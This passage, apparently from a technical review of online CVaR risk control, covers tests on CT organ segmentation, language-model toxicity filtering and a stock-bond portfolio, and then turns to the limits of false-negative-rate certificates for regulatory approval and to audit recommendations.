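The method's main weakness in medicine is that it reacts to losses only after they occur. Its guarantee covers the CVaR of all cases together, so a hospital could exceed its limit for months after installing a new scanner and compensate later with oversized masks. Those masks would not help the patients whose lesions the model had already missed.

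The language-model test used the same kind of toxicity filter as the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, but on answers from Llama 3.2-3B. The sampled answers were deliberately made more toxic over time, gradually in one version and in sudden jumps in another. CVaR at β = 0.85 stayed close to its limit of 0.10 in both versions, although the theorem would still allow an excess of about 0.15 after 10,000 cases.

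The portfolio test divided money between US shares and government bonds, using daily data from 1991 to 2025. The limit on CVaR at β = 0.85 was a daily loss of about 1%. Over rolling 180-day windows, CVaR rose modestly during the 2008 financial crisis and other periods of market stress but stayed near the limit on average.

Chen and colleagues described their fixed comparison setting as too cautious in the language-model test and in two shorter periods of the portfolio test, with a CVaR well below the limit. In those cases, the online method mainly avoided unnecessary caution. These comparisons therefore give little evidence of how quickly it would correct the failures on RAOS, where the fixed thresholds were not cautious enough.

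The method needs the true outline of every lesion it learns from, so a hospital could have radiologists outline the lesions in a random sample of scans and update λ only on those cases. If it sampled one scan in fifty, it would need half a million patients to make 10,000 updates. Using only the patients whose lesions doctors happen to find would take less work but would be misleading, because lesions that both the model and the doctor missed would never count as losses.

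### A certificate is not an approval

A certified threshold limits one kind of error in one population, but a regulator has to judge the whole product and the harm it could do in use. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. An FNR limit doesn't directly give either one. Missing a tenth of the liver may hardly affect an estimate of its volume, whereas missing a tenth of the duodenum could expose the missed part to radiation if the treatment plan protects only what the mask contains. A tail measure such as CVaR has the same problem, because it gives more weight to large FNR values rather than to severe injuries. To use it to control harm, the manufacturer would first have to define a loss that reflects that harm.

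Adhikary and colleagues state that their limits on the false negative rate (FNR) are not a full safety case. The FNR is defined only for patients who have the organ. Of the 74 RAOS patients in the complete-removal group, 34 still had a gallbladder. In the other 40, the model may outline a gallbladder that is no longer there, and this mistake would not affect the FNR. The separate thresholds can also produce masks that assign the same tissue to two organs.

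They recommend that an audit report the number of calibration cases, any thresholds that mark everything, the exact network used, the type of guarantee and the amount of healthy tissue inside the masks. For a CVaR limit, a reviewer would also need the level β, the reserve and the data used to choose it. Without β, a limit of 0.20 could refer to the worst half of patients or the worst hundredth.

The CT study and the study of warnings both used stored public images. Paul and colleagues did not measure whether their warnings help doctors correct more errors or work faster, but they plan a study with readers. Adhikary and colleagues call for a prospective test in which a hospital recertifies the six easier organs with about 25 of its own scans and reviews the other six by hand.
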